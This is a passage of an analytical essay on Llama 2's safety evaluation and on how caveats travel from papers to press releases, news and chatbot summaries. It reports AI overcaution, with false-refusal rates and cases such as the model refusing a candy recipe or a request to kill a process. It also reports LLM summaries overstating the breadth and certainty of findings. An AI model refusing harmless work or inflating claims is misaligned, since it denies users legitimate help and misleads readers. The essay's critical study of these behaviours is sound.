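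"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" warns that the content standards used for one of its safety charts are "likely to be biased towards the Llama 2-Chat models". Meta trained its models to follow guidelines for a safe answer and then tested them on the same categories of risk, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow different rules. Llama 2-Chat did worst on unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". A rater with other instructions might not have called that a safety violation.

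The raters agreed closely on Llama 2-Chat's answers, with an average agreement score (Gwet's AC2) of 0.92. This shows that they applied the rules consistently, which they could have done even if the rules were unfair to the other models.

A violation rate also favors models that say little. A safe but unhelpful answer scores 3, which doesn't count as a violation, and Falcon did well partly because it tended to reply in one or two sentences. The team noticed this and also reported average scores. Falcon averaged 3.88 and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat averaged 4.45, so Llama 2-Chat wasn't passing the test just by refusing everything.

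More than 350 people also took part in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Over several rounds with the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The average time a tester needed to find a prompt that worked therefore rose from about half an hour to more than two hours, which is a real improvement but would do little to stop a patient attacker.

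### Christmas crack and other false refusals

Anthropic's earlier assistant became evasive after training on human labels for harm, and Meta ran into a similar problem. To see how safety training affected helpfulness, Meta's team trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, with safety data ranging from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. The average score from the helpfulness reward model stayed flat, but researchers who talked to the models noticed that the ones with more safety training were more conservative, so they counted false refusals.

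False refusals were very rare on ordinary prompts, though they rose with the amount of safety data, from one to eight, or from 0.006% to 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts that the team wrote to sound dangerous but be harmless, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of candy, calling it "a dangerous and illegal drug". When asked how to make "a bomb drink" for a party, it warned about serving alcohol to minors.

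Touvron and colleagues call false refusal "overall rare", which is true for their ordinary prompts, but the rate for a given person depends on what that person asks. If one in twenty of a programmer's prompts resembled those in the borderline set, then at the higher rates the model would wrongly refuse about one prompt in 70, compared with one in 2,000 on Meta's ordinary prompts. This problem would barely show in an average over thousands of harmless everyday questions.

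The count may also miss answers that lecture the user without refusing. The team had noticed such answers as a side effect of context distillation, in which a model answers a prompt with an added instruction to be safe, then learns to give the same answer without it. When asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model without this training explained that the symbol came from the cartoonist Thomas Nast, while the model with it objected to political stereotyping and never explained the elephant. Meta limited this side effect by using the technique only on adversarial prompts, and only where the safety reward model preferred the new answer.

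Creative Bloq reported that some users complained soon after the release that the model was "preachy". The site reproduced an exchange in which someone asked how to kill a runaway process in Ubuntu, an operating system, and the model replied that the word "kill" was not appropriate for processes.

Independent researchers confirmed that the problem went beyond a few screenshots. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share words or phrasing with dangerous ones, plus 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2-Chat refused a large share of the safe questions, and more with Meta's original system prompt than without it. Like Meta's borderline set, XSTest consists of deliberately hard cases, so its refusal rates don't show how often the model refuses questions in everyday use.

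### Did the model outgrow its annotators?

In a discussion headed "Beyond Human Supervision", Touvron and colleagues argue that a model that imitates people's answers also learns from the bad ones and can't become better than the best writer among them. With RLHF, people only need to recognize a good answer, just as someone who can't paint can still judge a painting. A model might therefore learn to write better than any of the people who rate it. The team suggests that language models' "superior writing abilities", including their ability to surpass human annotators at certain tasks, are "fundamentally driven by RLHF".

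The argument is plausible, and "posit" marks the last part as a hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. One of the two studies the paper cites in support is titled *ChatGPT outperforms crowd-workers for text-annotation tasks*. Labeling text is a different skill from writing it, and comparing ChatGPT with crowdworkers can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of the rest of ChatGPT's training.

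However, Meta's own observations suggest that the model's ability to match its annotators came partly from training before RLHF. The team compared 180 human-written examples with the model's output after supervised fine-tuning alone and found that the model's answers were often just as good. After supervised training on safe answers, the model also began writing more detailed ones than the average annotator did. The most likely source of this ability is the vast amount of text in its original training.

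A chart in the same discussion shows the worst answers disappearing over successive rounds of RLHF. This supports the more modest claim, that RLHF removes bad answers, although the reward model's scores may not be a reliable measure of quality. The team didn't report a blind comparison between the finished model and its best annotators, which the stronger claim would have needed, so that claim goes beyond what was tested. It also assumes that people can recognize a better answer. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and the low agreement among Meta's raters both give some reason to doubt that.

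### The work left to developers

The abstract states no limitations, but in the introduction Touvron and colleagues write that testing was in English and "has not — and could not — cover all scenarios". They therefore advise developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before releasing an application. They repeat this advice in the model card, a summary of the model's properties at the end of the paper.

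The limitations section adds that the model may invent facts, give unqualified advice or produce harmful and biased text, and that people may misuse it. It says the model can also be too cautious: "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far". It calls the model's abilities in languages other than English "fragile". About 90% of the original training text was in English. German, the next most common language the team identified, made up 0.17%.

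A business that replaces ChatGPT with Llama 2-Chat gets a model of similar helpfulness for many purposes, but these caveats mean it also takes over the risk management that OpenAI had been doing. In its *Responsible Use Guide*, Meta (2023) asks developers to "put in place appropriate risk-management processes". Small companies attracted by a free model are probably the least able to do this.

### The launch post and the "ChatGPT rival"

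Meta (2023) announced the models on 18 July 2023 in *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*. The post includes no evaluation results and no comparison with ChatGPT, so Meta claimed less about the models' quality there than its researchers did in their abstract.

Meta's launch post lists no specific limitations either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted particular faults in their launch posts. Meta writes that it has identified the models' "shortcomings" and refers readers to the paper for them. Someone who read only the post would learn that people inside and outside the company had red-teamed the models, but not that the models might refuse harmless requests or work poorly in Spanish.

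Meta's boldest claim in the post is that an open approach is "safer", because outside developers can test the models and solve problems quickly "as a community". The paper contains no experimental evidence for or against this. Outsiders did find problems, including over-refusal, and Meta could use their findings to improve its next models, but it couldn't recall or repair the copies people had already downloaded. Later studies also found that a little further fine-tuning could undo much of a chat model's safety training, so we can learn little about modified versions from Meta's safety results.

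The post did not mention ChatGPT, so journalists made the comparison themselves. The Associated Press story that CBS News published as *Facebook parent Meta makes public its ChatGPT rival LLaMA* opens by describing a system that "rivals the likes of ChatGPT and Google's Bard". This was plainly true if "rivals" means "competes with". If it means "is as good as", it was roughly true of ChatGPT, but only for tasks without programming, and readers could not have inferred that condition from the word. ITPro's *Meta’s Llama 2 is the ‘first’ free ChatGPT competitor* was more careful, noting that the model was less powerful than ChatGPT in some instances.

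Other early stories stayed close to Meta's announcement. Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2, an AI language model* repeats the points about red-teaming and responsible use, and adds the concern that malicious users may ignore the license. SiliconANGLE's *Meta partners with Microsoft to distribute next-gen LLaMA 2 AI model* (2023) reports that Meta used more than a million human annotations "to produce higher safety and quality". It also gives the size of the 13-billion-parameter model as 10 billion. Neither article includes evaluation results or the caveats about the evaluations. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) did challenge Meta, but over its motives. It pointed out that Meta is itself a big company, in response to Meta's claim that openness would benefit everyone and not just a few big companies.

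The caveats about quality reached readers mostly through writers who had looked at the paper. In August, Fortune (2023) attributed the comparison with ChatGPT to the paper's human evaluations and added that the model couldn't yet fully compare with GPT-4. It described Llama 2 as "close behind" ChatGPT, which is slightly more modest than what Touvron and colleagues had found. The blog Tech Review by Sai (2023), in text that seems to come from TechCrunch, kept the most important caveat, telling readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" because the tests might not cover coding and reasoning sufficiently. But it understated the gap with GPT-4 by calling Llama 2's benchmark results "slightly worse", when Llama 2 scored 57 on school mathematics and GPT-4 scored 92.

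The safety results were easier to misread. MultiLingual's *Meta researchers share Llama 2, a safer, open-source large language model* said the model appeared to be "safer — that is, less biased" than others such as PaLM. Meta's comparison measured unsafe answers to adversarial prompts, and Meta tested bias separately. If the warning about content standards had appeared beside the headline, "safer" would have become "safer by Meta's standards", a much less newsworthy claim.

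### What Meta changed later

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it acknowledged developers' complaints about over-refusal and said the new models were significantly less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless prompts.

Meta's safety testing continued to attract criticism. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 and reported tests of whether the model would increase catastrophic risks, such as terrorists developing weapons. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave Meta credit for testing voluntarily. But as far as the group could tell from the technical report, Meta had tested only the version it had fine-tuned for safety. Terrorists would be least likely to use that version, because anyone can download the model and retrain it.

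The claim that Llama models might substitute for closed models later became easier to defend. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues' Llama 2-Chat matched OpenAI's second-best model in a comparison that excluded programming. A year later, Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported that some developers found Llama 3.1 at or near the level of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. But the largest version required extremely high-end hardware, so most developers would still send their prompts to someone else's servers.

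## What studies show about caveats in papers, press releases and news

Touvron and colleagues disclosed that their comparison with ChatGPT contained no programming prompts, and several of the first news stories about Llama 2 left that out. Research on health news suggests that journalists mostly repeat the level of caution in a press release, and that cautious releases lose little or no coverage. There is less evidence about readers. People interpret a claim somewhat more narrowly when it includes a few qualifying words. Researchers have mostly tested headlines, abstracts and single sentences, so the effect of a caveat on page 20 has to be inferred.

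### Where exaggeration enters health news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its journal article and any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They counted a text as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the article did, made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, or drew bolder conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

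| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study is correlational, as the team points out, so something in a journal article might lead the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate in the same way independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so they probably pick up the exaggeration there. Scientists usually approve these releases before they go out, and Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists responsible for most of the exaggeration.

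Exaggeration didn't bring press releases much more news coverage. Among releases with causal claims, 57% of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team compared press releases with the journal article, including its abstract, so a release that repeated an overstated abstract counted as accurate. By that standard, the omission of the condition about respectful prompts from OpenAI's launch post would not count as an inaccuracy, because the abstract of the InstructGPT paper omits it too.

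Two later studies found the same link between press releases and news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined releases from prominent science and medical journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) examined university releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The same group reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) that press releases had improved since the original study, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the study caused the improvement.

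### A randomized trial of caution

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that suggested changes to press releases. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlational study. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories.

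| Share of news stories with | Change suggested, or not | Change present in the final release, or not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56%, 52% | 60%, 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62%, 60% | 67%, 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15%, 10% | 20%, under 1% |

The middle column preserves the randomization, and only the first difference in it is statistically significant. That effect came mainly from the releases that got both suggestions. The trial had little chance of finding more, because many press offices had already become cautious on their own. Even without wording suggestions, the main claims matched the evidence in 82% of the observational releases, compared with 91% of those that got suggestions.

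The differences in the last column are much larger, but they don't come from a randomized comparison. Press offices may write careful releases about studies that journalists would have treated carefully anyway. This is a serious objection to the first two rows but a weaker one to the third, because journalists almost never explained the limits of the evidence unless the release had done so. Even when the release did explain them, four in five stories left the explanation out.

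Adams and colleagues also detected no drop in coverage, with 55% of releases leading to news both with and without the suggested wording. Releases with an explicit statement about cause and effect got more coverage than those without (66% against 52%), but press offices may have been more willing to add one when they expected a study to attract attention.

### What carries over to a company's launch post

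Technology journalists also work from announcements, so a caveat in a launch post should be more likely to reach the news than one in the paper. The InstructGPT coverage mostly fits this, although some journalists looked further and reported that the model had not improved on bias, which the post omitted. Journalists also introduce some errors themselves, even when the release is accurate, and Fortune's parameter-count error came at least partly from its own reporting.

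The finding about coverage is harder to apply to OpenAI or Meta. Universities compete for attention and need to know whether a caveat makes coverage less likely, but these companies will get coverage almost whatever they write. They are more likely to worry that a caveat will put off customers or investors, which the health studies didn't measure. Customers also read launch posts directly, without a journalist in between who might consult an outside expert.

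The kinds of exaggeration differ too. A trained coder can tell from a study's design whether it supports a causal claim, but only someone who has read the results can decide whether "preferred to GPT-3" needs the words "without a few-shot prompt".

### Do readers respond to a qualification?

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Some were generics, which are present-tense claims about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as the claim that statins reduce the risk of heart problems. Others were in the past tense or included a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants used a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone, to rate how widely each finding applied. The past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and the hedges by 0.30.

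Readers found hedged findings slightly less credible than generics, by 0.14 points, and past-tense findings very slightly more credible. An author who wants to be believed and understood might therefore do best to report what happened in the study, in the past tense.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers took the generics more narrowly than laypeople did. This matters for an abstract, which experts write and newcomers also read. The claim that InstructGPT models are more truthful than GPT-3 is a generic. A specialist may assume that it allows exceptions, but a newcomer has less reason to suspect that the smallest model is one. (The experiment included no claims about AI, so this is an extrapolation.)

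A second experiment is less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied causal language in social-science papers that used data collected at a single point in time, which can rarely establish causes. The share of these papers with causal wording in the title or abstract rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the university's *Narrative License*. The team also tested 1,105 readers. Readers were less likely to see causal evidence in a paper's abstract if it carried a label about the method or used the language of association, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026).

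But Silicon Canals reports that the team found no significant difference when it asked indirectly, by having readers judge whether changing one thing would change the other. Reading the abstract had itself barely changed their beliefs. People seem able to notice a caveat and answer a question about it correctly without changing their beliefs much.

These readers were shown the qualification, but readers of a paper have to find a caveat that is in an appendix. Dozens of specialists missed footnote B in the InstructGPT launch post for ten months.

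### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about a paper from a chatbot's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion generalized if it was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The numbers were much higher for most models' summaries of the same abstracts:

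| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse in every model here except Claude, and the reason is unknown. Summarizing doesn't by itself force writers to generalize. When experts summarized 100 full medical articles for a journal's digest, their conclusions were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

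Peters and Chin-Yee suggest RLHF as one possible cause, since raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely. They didn't test this.

A broader conclusion isn't necessarily false, and the team explicitly did not judge whether the generalizations were justified. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release from Peters's own university, Utrecht, omits this distinction and says that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but advises some skepticism about its conclusions, and points out how specific its definition of overgeneralization is.

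A later study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured certainty instead of breadth. It had five models, most of them newer, rewrite single sentences. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its degree of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. For two of them, rewriting in the style of a newspaper raised the figure to about 75%. Across the tasks, most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. The share of radiology findings that a version of Claude 4.5 made more certain rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. Another language model judged the certainty, and people agree only weakly on which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact rates.

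Many papers are behind paywalls, so an AI model summarizing them may see only the abstract and miss caveats in the full text. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. The humanities and social-science journals showed little difference. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, so results may differ for other fields and models.

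A label beside the claim does seem to help. Silicon Canals reports that in the Pennsylvania experiments, GPT-4.1 made causal claims in 99.3% of its summaries of the original abstracts. Rewording the abstracts to describe associations lowered the rate only to 89.8%, but adding a note about the method lowered it to 41.7%.

### Checklists and the 140-word limitations section

Ouyang and colleagues answered yes on the NeurIPS checklist for the InstructGPT paper to the questions of whether the abstract matched the results and whether they had described the limitations. The answer about limitations is plainly right. The answer about the abstract is fair for the claim about preferences but generous for the one about toxicity. The checklist has no question about how far a caveat is from the claim it qualifies, so researchers can honestly answer yes even if few readers will ever see the caveat.

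The main computational-linguistics conferences made a limitations section compulsory from late 2022. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the contents of 16,067 such sections from two of these conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before the rule, while every paper at EMNLP 2025 had one.

The typical limitations section had a median length of about 140 words in 2025 and covers roughly three kinds of limitation. At ACL in 2020, when the sections were voluntary, they averaged 1.6 kinds in about the same space. The sections also differ little between research areas. The team compared 29 areas on 40 kinds of limitation, and about 97% of the combinations of area and limitation did not differ significantly from the average for the field. Papers written entirely at large companies were less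 likely to admit a limited scope (57%) than papers with no large-company authors (64%).

Authors often follow a limitation with a promise of future work, which Thaeprasit and colleagues call a "soft landing". In 90 papers from 2025, the limitations section contained no openly stated limitation. In some of these, the authors said only that an extension remained for future research, without admitting that the present study lacked it. The limitations paragraph of the DPO paper comes close to this, because Rafailov and colleagues phrase most of their doubts as questions for later work.

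Formulaic limitations sections can still be informative. For *LimGen* (2024), researchers read 60 papers closely and also found many that presented future plans as limitations. But in more than half of the papers, readers could not easily have worked out the stated limitation from the rest of the text.

*BAGELS* (2025) cites earlier findings that authors may underreport their limitations or hedge them carefully. Its dataset adds reviewers' comments on 2,802 NeurIPS papers. *REAL ML* (2022) offers authors a worksheet that allows about ten minutes to explore each limitation.

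### Overclaiming, underclaiming and the short abstract

How prominent a caveat should be depends partly on which mistake one fears more. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) worried about claims that go beyond the evidence. They criticized papers that present speculation as explanation, fail to identify where an improvement comes from, use mathematics to impress, or choose words with misleading connotations. The 2023 comparison of DPO with PPO did not identify the source of the improvement, since part of DPO's advantage came from poor tuning of PPO. The word "constitution" may have had misleading connotations, since many journalists took it to mean a set of rules that Claude must obey. Lipton and Steinhardt agree that the field corrects itself, but say it does so because people keep arguing about standards.

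Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers who want to counter hype sometimes exaggerate how badly language systems fail, for instance by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. Bowman argues that this damages researchers' credibility when they warn about present harms and leaves people less prepared for powerful systems. Claims of failure need the same checking as claims of success. The title *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also claims more than the paper's evidence supports, which readers could easily overlook because the message is cautious.

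Authors can reasonably defend leaving caveats out of an abstract, since it has room for perhaps 200 words and the paper has a limitations section for the rest. If Ouyang and colleagues had listed every condition on their results, few readers would have finished the abstract, and the important caveats would have been hard to pick out from the minor ones.

Limited space is a good reason to omit details such as how often the contractors agreed with one another, but a poor reason to omit a condition without which a result disappears, because such a condition is often short. Ouyang and colleagues included the four words "on our prompt distribution", and could have qualified their toxicity result with five more, "when asked to be respectful".
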